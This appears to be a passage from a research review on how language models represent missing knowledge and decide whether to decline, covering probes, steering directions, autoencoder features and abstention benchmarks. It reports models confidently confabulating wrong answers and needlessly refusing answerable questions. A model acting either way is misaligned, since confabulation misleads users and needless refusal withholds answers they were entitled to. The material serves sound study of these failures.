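In the largest model of each of the four families, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Classifiers given only the spelling reached at most 0.79. Spelling therefore accounts for much of the probes' success but not all of it. Comparing the probes with these classifiers is a stricter check than a correlation over ordinary text.

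Of these four models, only Gemma 4 12B ever declined. Brzezinka computed the average difference between activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones, then added or subtracted it at layer 30.

| Athletes | Declined, unaltered model | Declined, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 100%, when pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | 0%, when pushed towards "familiar" |

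After the second change, the model wrote fluent invented biographies. Random directions of the same size never made it decline and mostly produced garbled text. This is good evidence that a familiarity direction can control refusals in a newer Gemma model. But the experiment has the same limitation that Che and Li identified. Because Brzezinka changed every token throughout the answer, it doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction at its natural strength.

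Gemma 4's refusals also depended on the kind of question. It declined 52–64% of questions about real people in the three professions but only 3% of those about real cities. The model seems to combine recognition with a rule such as "be careful with biographies", which is consistent with a second stage that uses more than the name.

Probes trained on questions in one language mostly worked in another. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English ones about the same names, and the reverse. The probes kept 96–101% of their original AUROC. When the test used names that weren't in the probes' training data, probes on four models from the Polish Bielik family kept 98–100%, but those on two Gemma 4 models kept only 74–93%. The names were spelled the same way in both languages, so the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise a name in another alphabet.

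Training on Polish text did change what the models recognised. PLLuM 12B is the general-purpose model Mistral NeMo with further training in Polish. Its probe's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of visits to a name's Polish Wikipedia page, compared with 0.10 for Mistral NeMo. The correlation was 0.09 for Gemma 4 12B, whose signal separated real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous Polish names from obscure ones.

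The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, a quarter of which were about names Brzezinka had made up. Their activations separated real names from invented ones about as well as Gemma's did, so they lacked the second stage.

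## Unanswerable questions and the decision to decline

A model can recognise every name in a question and still be unable to answer it because the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. One test passage places Norman architecture after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic. A model can't answer "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" from this passage, but it could mistakenly pick one of the styles named there.

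The answer is missing from the input passage, not from the model's weights, so the model has to compare the question with the passage and detect that nothing in the passage answers the question.

### Finding a direction for "unanswerable"

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal of such gaps in two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They drew 4,000 questions from each of four collections. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage:

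- SQuAD 2.0 pairs Wikipedia passages with unanswerable questions that look plausible.
- RepLiQA uses documents written about topics that don't appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory.
- Natural Questions contains real users' questions. The unanswerable ones come with a similar paragraph from the right article that lacks the answer.
- MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable ones, a similar but unhelpful paragraph replaces at least one of these.

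Every prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues then found a direction and used it in three steps:

1. They took the average activation for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the question and the reply, which gave many candidate directions.
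2. They added each candidate to the model's activations on a separate set of questions. They measured log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the candidate with the highest average.
3. To classify a new question, they projected its activation onto the chosen direction and compared the result with a threshold.

The chosen directions came from near the middle of each network.

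The second step is useful because a direction that separates two groups well may have little effect on the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this for truthfulness in three chat models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The direction that best separated true from false answers shifted the models' preference towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between the two groups' averages did, when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

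### The direction transfers better than its threshold

On new questions from the same collection, the direction had an average F1 of 83.7% in Llama and 82.4% in Gemma, counting the answerable and unanswerable classes equally. A logistic regression classifier trained on the activations did slightly better, at 86.5% and 87.8%. When Lavi and colleagues tested both methods on four collections they hadn't used for training, the direction did better than the classifier on three and worse on MuSiQue.

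The threshold often failed to transfer, as these results for Llama show:

| Direction from | Tested on | Threshold from | Unanswerable questions classified correctly | Answerable questions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | SQuAD | SQuAD | 80.3% | 85.2% |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | SQuAD | 97.9% | 16.4% |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | MuSiQue | 18.5% | 99.6% |
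| MuSiQue | SQuAD | SQuAD | 78.1% | 87.0% |

With the threshold set on SQuAD, the method labels almost every MuSiQue question unanswerable. With the threshold set on MuSiQue, it labels almost every SQuAD question answerable. Resetting the threshold fixes both problems without changing the direction, but it requires labelled questions from the new dataset.

The errors also partly cancel out when averaged. Lavi and colleagues report that the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by only 7.4% on new collections, but this figure combines results as different as 97.9% and 18.5%.

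With the threshold reset, the same directions reached an F1 of 71–79% on a collection that includes subjective questions and questions without a scientific consensus. They did worse on questions with false assumptions, at 59–62%.

### Missing answer or readiness to decline?

When Lavi and colleagues added the chosen direction strongly, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction therefore affects whether a model declines. This doesn't show that the direction represents a missing answer, because the selection step favoured any direction that made the word "unanswerable" more likely.

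The classification results are better evidence of a signal for the gap itself. The direction identified more unanswerable questions than the models declined, even with the instruction to reply "unanswerable". The activations therefore contained information that the models didn't always use in their replies. But two of the collections create unanswerable questions by swapping paragraphs, so some of this information may be about how well the passage matches the question in general.

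Lavi and colleagues also checked 100 of the errors by hand. They attributed 53 to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. For example, one collection labels "Where is the ileum located in the body?" unanswerable, although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. They didn't check the correct classifications this way, so wrong labels may also have made some failures look like successes.

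### Predicting a refusal before the first word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies questions that come without a passage, so the model has to answer from memory or decline. The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Most concern events after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Kazei also included questions about obscure older facts, because otherwise a probe for wrong answers could succeed just by detecting recent dates.

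The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B responded:

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, well known | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Older, obscure | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Recent | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen never declined to answer an older question, although it got 156 of them wrong. When asked who directed *Three Colours: Blue*, it confidently named Jean-Pierre Jeunet instead of Krzysztof Kieślowski.

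Kazei then trained a linear probe on the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, to predict whether the model would decline or confabulate. The probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For comparison, Kazei trained classifiers on only the question's text and category.

| Model | Probe | Best classifier without activations | Difference |
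|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 82.0% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 67.6% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 93.6% | 2.2 points |

For Llama, the difference is no larger than the variation between test runs. Llama declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed, so the text alone is nearly enough to predict the outcome. On two other question collections, a probe for Llama's refusals outperformed the text, by 18 points on PopQA and 25 on TriviaQA.

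The probe for Qwen worked best at the last layer, from which the model computes its first word. In a sample of 30 refusals, all began with a stock opening such as "As of", compared with 3 of 30 confabulations, so the first word would predict refusals about as well as the probe does. The probe therefore shows that Qwen is about to decline, but not that it has a separate representation of its ignorance. Gemma's probe worked best at layer 19 of 26, so in that model the information appears well before the output.

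### Three directions that produce the same opening

Kazei compared three directions that might control Qwen's refusals. One came from the probe, and another was a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes the word "as". Kazei found the third by optimizing a vector directly to make refusal openings as likely as possible. Although the three directions are 50–81° apart, a strong enough push along any of them makes Qwen begin its answer like a refusal.

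The table shows what happened when Kazei pushed the activation along the probe's direction, only at the last token of the prompt. The push was about as large as the activation, and each row covers 30 questions.

| Original response | Pushed towards declining | Pushed away from declining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% begin like a refusal, 30% decline | 10% decline |
| Refusal | 100% decline | 77% give a wrong answer, 17% decline |
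| Correct answer | 57% still correct | 93% still correct |

Most of the new openings didn't lead to a refusal. Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen originally named the wrong person. After the push, its answer began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong person. Kazei got much the same result without changing any activations. When he made "As" the first word of the answer, Qwen declined 37% of the questions, so the directions seem to work mainly by changing the first word.

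The opposite push left nearly all correct answers intact. It also turned most refusals into wrong answers and very few into correct ones, so Qwen usually lacked the correct answer when it declined. Both results suggest that the direction controls whether Qwen starts to decline, and that the fact, if Qwen has it, is represented elsewhere.

The results for Gemma are only partly similar. With pushes no larger than its activations, 30–40% of wrong answers became refusals, compared with 3–20% with pushes in random directions. But pushes of that size in the opposite direction changed few of Gemma's refusals.

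### No feature for confabulation

Kazei also searched the 32,768 features of Qwen's sparse autoencoder for one that marks confabulation. Several features accompany refusals, including one for cautious wording that is active on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers. The feature that best distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones responds to awards, a topic on which Qwen does badly, and is active on only 22% of wrong answers.

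Kazei concludes that Qwen confabulates when it tries to answer in its ordinary way but the fact is missing. In terms of the four codes, the missing fact would have a zero code, and declining would have its own active feature. This would explain the 156 wrong answers to older questions, because a zero code alone can't make Qwen more likely to decline.

The failed search is weak evidence for a zero code. Kazei examined one layer, and the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in Qwen's activations there. Its makers had also trained it on the base model instead of the chat model. A signal could lie in the half it missed or be spread over many features. Brzezinka's probes did find a signal for invented names in a larger Qwen3 model that never declined to answer.

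Sadeghi and Becker found that confabulations also differ in how easily they can be turned into refusals. They asked three newer or larger models 4,000 questions from PopQA, then sampled five further answers to each question. They called an error confident if the model repeated its wrong answer in at least four of the five samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two. They then shifted the models' activations along the average difference in activations between questions the model answered correctly at least once in six attempts and questions it never answered correctly.

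| Model | Uncertain errors that became refusals | Confident errors that became refusals | Increase in refusals among questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +5 points | +7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 points | +4 points | +3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | +2 points | +1 point |

Random directions had a smaller effect but also changed uncertain errors more than confident ones, so part of the difference is that uncertain answers are easier to change. The push rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when the model had given the right one in another attempt. As in Kazei's experiments, the push affected whether the model declined much more than it affected the model's access to facts.

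### Does post-training set the default?

According to Kazei, Qwen tries to answer by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal. In conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default unless recognition switches that default off. Kazei suggests that post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, determines the default.

The differences among the three small models fit this explanation. Of the recent questions each failed, Qwen declined 37.4%, Gemma 55.2% and Llama 97.5%. Kazei's totals also imply that Llama declined 25 of the 57 older questions it failed, so recency isn't the only thing that leads it to decline. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no comparable stage.

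Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of PopQA questions, while the larger Qwen3-4B declined 1.6%, about the same as Qwen3-1.7B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's activations also carried more information about whether its answers would be right. They improved the prediction on PopQA by 24.9 points over the question text, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals.

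Post-training is a plausible explanation, but these model families also differ in their original training data and design. A fairer test would compare two kinds of post-training on the same base model. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some evidence for the post-training explanation within a single model, because it declines by default only in the chat format, which models learn in post-training.

High refusal rates also don't show which circuit a model uses. Llama could have a feature for declining that is on by default, or it could have a sensitive detector for questions it can't answer. Measuring its refusal features on neutral messages would help to tell these apart. The same test still needs to be done on Claude's circuit.

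### Images that don't support an answer

*Dr. No* looked in LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, for sparse autoencoder features that separate unanswerable questions about pictures from answerable ones. The researchers created 20,000 unanswerable multiple-choice questions by pairing questions with the wrong image, asking about absent objects, adding false assumptions or removing the right answer from the options.

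They kept only the examples that the model handled correctly, then looked for features that were more active either when it chose "Unanswerable" or when it gave an answer. The best single feature, at layer 24, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. As with Kazei's probe, this score may partly reflect the response the model was about to give, because in the examples they kept, the model chose "Unanswerable" for every unanswerable question and answered all the others.

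The researchers then strengthened three abstention features and weakened three answering features while the model read the prompt. They made the change larger when the abstention features were already active. On one benchmark, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%.

Another benchmark distinguishes three reasons why none of the answer options is correct. A model gets credit only if it declines the unanswerable version of a question and answers the ordinary version correctly. The last column gives the best result from methods that reject answers when the model seems uncertain, for example when it assigns them a low probability.

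| Problem | Unaltered model | With changed features | Best uncertainty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer missing from the options | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

Changing the features helped in all three cases but beat the uncertainty methods only when the question didn't fit the image. In that case, the question and the image are both in the model's input. When the right answer is missing from the options, the model has to work out the answer and then detect that no option matches it, much like a judge looking for omissions in a clinical note.

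A lack of examples alone doesn't explain the method's weakness on missing options, since a quarter of the artificial unanswerable questions had this problem. In a text-only test of Qwen3.5-2B, features from unanswerable maths problems improved the balance between answering and declining on other maths problems but not on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. *Dr. No* concludes that no single abstention signal covers all these cases.

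### Different reasons for declining

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared ambiguous questions with questions about things that don't exist. They built pairs of questions that differed in only one part. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced real names with invented ones. They calculated a direction for each reason to abstain by taking the difference between the average activations for the two versions across 64 pairs.

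In Qwen3-4B, adding either direction in the middle layers made the model decline more questions of the matching kind. Models also decline requests because they are harmful. Itai and colleagues and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) both report that this kind of refusal has linear structure too, and that it overlaps only partly with the structure of other kinds.

Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge share a component, because their cosine similarity was 0.16, while two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That is too low a baseline for real activations, since they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Even unrelated differences between groups of questions could overlap by more than 0.02. Stronger evidence is that changing activations along one direction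 also affected how often the model declined the other kind of question.

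## Using internal signals to detect missing knowledge

A detector reads a model's activations and flags questions the model probably can't answer correctly, whether or not it would decline to answer them. One design flags a question when a signal that accompanies known material is missing, and another does so when a signal that accompanies ignorance appears.

If a model represents missing knowledge only by the absence of a "known" signal, a detector has to check for that absence. If the model also has a separate "unknown" feature, the detector can read that feature instead. When the feature is on by default, both methods make the same mistakes, because the feature is active whenever recognition fails to suppress it.

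### How each design fails

Suppose users ask 800 questions that a model can answer and 200 that it can't. The rates in this table are invented.

| Alarm when | Questions | Alarms on known | Alarms on unknown | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" signal is missing | Same domain as in training | 40 (5%) | 180 (90%) | 82% |
| "Known" signal is missing | New domain | 160 (20%) | 180 (90%) | 53% |
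| "Unknown" signal appears | All the unknowns are invented names | 16 (2%) | 180 (90%) | 92% |
| "Unknown" signal appears | Half the unknowns are obscure facts about famous people | 16 (2%) | 100 (50%) | 86% |

In the second row, the model can answer the questions, but they often fail to activate the "known" signal because their wording is unusual or their topic is specialized. The detector still catches 180 unknown questions, but nearly half of its alarms are now false.

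In the last row, the detector's builders used only invented names. The detector catches 90 of the 100 questions about such names but only 10 of the 100 about famous people, so the number of unknown questions that pass without an alarm rises from 20 to 100. This failure is harder to notice because 86% of the alarms are still right. A reviewer would find it only by checking answers that raised no alarm.

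### Do models register what they lack?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 20 language models on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer. They looked for expressions of uncertainty in the responses and concluded that the models have some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but much less than people have.

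Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly name it as his birthplace, and its activations could look the same as when it recalls a fact. The paper was first titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*.

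To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

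The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
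| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a detector caught 86.7% of unassociated errors and raised false alarms on 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60.1% and raised false alarms on 32.1% of correct answers. At these rates, with 800 correct answers and 200 errors, 74% of its alarms would be right if all the errors were unassociated, but only 32% if they were all associated.

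These results fit the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Andrej Karpathy, where a familiar name suppressed the features for declining to answer even though the model named the wrong paper. But the way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors partly builds in their conclusion. They count an error as associated only if it depends on the name more than a typical correct answer does, so these errors already resemble correct recall by one internal measure. They cite similar results from corrupting activations at the name or at the last token as independent support. But those interventions disrupt the same route from the name to the answer, so they add less than three separate tests would.

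The study shows that detectors miss many associated errors, a recognisable kind of mistake. These made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall and about 29% of its wrong answers about the most popular people. Even for these errors, a score of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations contain some information about whether the answer is right.

Internal signals of missing knowledge may be stronger in larger models. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes to predict from the prompt whether a chat model would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.64 and 0.59 in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and between 0.80 and 0.88 in three models with 7 to 14 billion. The samples were small, so the individual scores are imprecise. The scores are also compatible with Cheang and colleagues' results, because a probe can score well overall if most of the errors are unassociated. The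 two studies suggest that internal signals indicate whether a subject is familiar to the model much more reliably than whether a familiar association answers the question.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions need different signals

Wagner also compared questions that models answered correctly, questions they answered wrongly and questions with no definite answer. He measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer, and trained a separate probe to predict from the activations whether a question was answerable. The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 is the average question.

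| Question | Confidence | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the rest but hardly distinguishes wrong answers from unanswerable questions. A threshold on confidence alone therefore rejects many correct answers before it blocks most unanswerable questions. The answerability score identifies unanswerable questions but hardly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

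The answerability probe reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware across the five models. But a classifier given only the question's words scored 0.87, so, as in Kazei's controls, much of the result comes from wording. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on false assumptions. On CREPE, the words-only classifier scored 0.59, the models' confidence scored 0.50–0.58, and probes on the activations scored 0.69–0.73. Asking a model directly whether the question's assumptions were sound scored at best 0.67. So the activations contain a signal beyond the wording, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest.

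### A readable signal that doesn't change the answer

Llama 3.1 8B didn't challenge any of 120 false assumptions from CREPE under an ordinary prompt, although a probe could partly detect them. Wagner then told the model, for either every question or only some, to point out false assumptions instead of answering.

| When the model received the instruction | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
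|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| For a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| For the 35% that the probe found most suspicious | 42% | 14% |

When the model always received the instruction, it challenged sound questions almost as often as unsound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of questions with false assumptions and 78% of sound questions. The instruction made the models object more often, but they made little use of the information in their activations. The probe used some of that information to help distinguish unsound questions from sound ones.

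With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the probe raised the share of challenges that were justified from 56% to 75%. Wagner writes that it "roughly triples challenge precision", which overstates the gain if precision means this share. Only about a quarter of the questions in the original forum data have false assumptions, so the same challenge rates would raise the share from 30% to 50% there. A justified challenge can also contain a wrong correction. When Llama always received the instruction, an automatic check accepted its correction for only 47% of the false assumptions.

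Models trained to reason at length before answering show a similar gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes express uncertainty in their written reasoning and still give a definite final answer.

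### How often models decline

AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Asking for the weight counts as abstention, as does saying "I don't know".

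Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to how well they declined to answer when they should. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. On questions that should have been declined, two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse even on maths and science, the subjects their training emphasised, and often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but it was no better at declining the others and sometimes got worse.

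Checkpoints from another model, Tülu 3, help to locate the cause. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", so this training gives the model no incentive to abstain.

These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) later found the same pattern. Across six pairs of models, the gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning model than in its chat counterpart. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The paper's remedy is to reward shorter reasoning.

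How often a model declines to answer also affects how often it makes things up. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to describe randomly chosen people, places and works, and to give three particular facts about each. An automatic filter compared each response with the subject's Wikipedia description.

| Response | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the subject | 38.8% | 38.8% |
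| Didn't match (hallucinated) | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |

Robertson and colleagues treat the equal scores in the first row as equal breadth of knowledge. This may underestimate Llama's knowledge, because Llama could have declined some questions it was able to answer. Declining also didn't improve accuracy on details. When their responses matched the subject, both models got about half of the requested facts wrong, as might happen if they recognised a name but lacked the particular fact.

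GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined far more often, each on about half of the questions, and gpt-oss-20B declined 56%. But gpt-oss-20B still described the wrong thing in 49.6% of the responses it gave, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5 mini, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model declines the right questions. GPT-5 mini may also know more.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures guessing separately from knowledge. Its hallucination rate is how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. A model that answers 68 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 16 has a rate of 50%. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, currently ranks Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (*All evaluations*).

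### Training a model to decline

The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing situations that call for abstention made both chat and reasoning models decline to answer more often, without many more needless refusals. They doubt that the prompt improves the models' ability to reason about uncertainty.

A model can be trained to produce a specific output when it lacks an answer, either a sentence such as "I don't know" or a special token reserved for that purpose. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) builds such training examples from the questions a model gets wrong. To decline at the right times, the model still needs some internal difference between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

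Cheang and colleagues' training experiment shows that when that difference is too small, a model may not learn to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had originally answered correctly. With 800 known questions and 200 unassociated errors, these rates would produce 164 useful refusals and 236 needless ones. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

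Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, c for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of answering correctly gets an average reward of p for trying, so abstaining gets more reward when p is below c.

In practice, ordinary training with this reward often collapsed, and the model declined everything. A small example shows why it can't easily recover. Suppose c is 0.4 and the model declines 98% of the time, answers correctly 1% of the time and answers wrongly 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.402. The usual method raises the score for a correct answer in proportion to

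0.01 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.006

This push is tiny because correct answers are so rare. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) × log(probability of a correct answer) + c × log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

The logarithm cancels the factor of 0.01, so the push becomes 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59, roughly a hundred times stronger. But if none of the model's sampled attempts at a problem succeeds, the first term has no effect on that training step, so the model can still learn to decline problems it never solves.

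They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, with an instruction in each prompt that told the model how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, moving from the least to the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. That is a good trade, but the least cautious setting solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the fall amounts to at least about 15% of its correct answers.

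Caution doesn't always have this drawback. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where a player can stop safely before clearing the board, the same method reduced the share of games lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised the share completed from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for stopping safely steered the model towards positions where finishing was easier.

The maths training also carried over to AbstentionBench, where the trained model's average F1 for abstention was 0.677 at the most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for the standard chat version of Qwen3-4B. Some of this improvement may come from the cautious instruction, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt alone can increase abstention. At a less cautious setting, the trained model scored only 0.472.

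### Detectors on activations

A detector can use a signal that the model ignores in its answer, without retraining the model. Wagner tested a rule under which the system answers only if the answerability and confidence scores are both high enough. He set the thresholds so that the system would answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of wrong answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this rule kept 12 of the 16 correct answers (75%), while a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 (31%). This is a small sample. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, it met both limits with the required statistical confidence 68 times for Llama but only 18 times for Gemma 2 2B. A limit of 50% is very lenient, and he couldn't guarantee a stricter one for any of the five models.

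Needless refusals were much more common on CREPE, where the signal is weaker. To answer at most 15% of the questions with false assumptions, the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had to decline at least 75% of the questions without them.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. They first measured how far each response's features were from the average for correct answers, and used this distance to find the layers where errors diverge most. Using the distance itself to detect errors would have the same weakness as relying on a missing "known" signal, because an unusual correct answer can also be far from the average. Their final detector instead uses activity associated with errors. It is a linear probe trained on the 100 features, out of 131,072, that most strongly favoured the wrong answer over the right one.

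They report better detection than earlier methods on both the training dataset and a separate one, TriviaQA. Such averages can still hide poor detection of associated errors, so Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

### Sampling the same question several times

Sampling-based methods collect several answers to the same question from a model and use disagreement among them as a sign of missing knowledge. They don't need access to the activations, so they also work on models available only through an online service. But generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and in Cheang and colleagues' comparison, disagreement was worse than the best probe at detecting both kinds of error.

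A model that has learned a wrong association tends to repeat it, so its answers agree with each other, as they did for the confident errors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking the answer against an outside source to catch errors like these.
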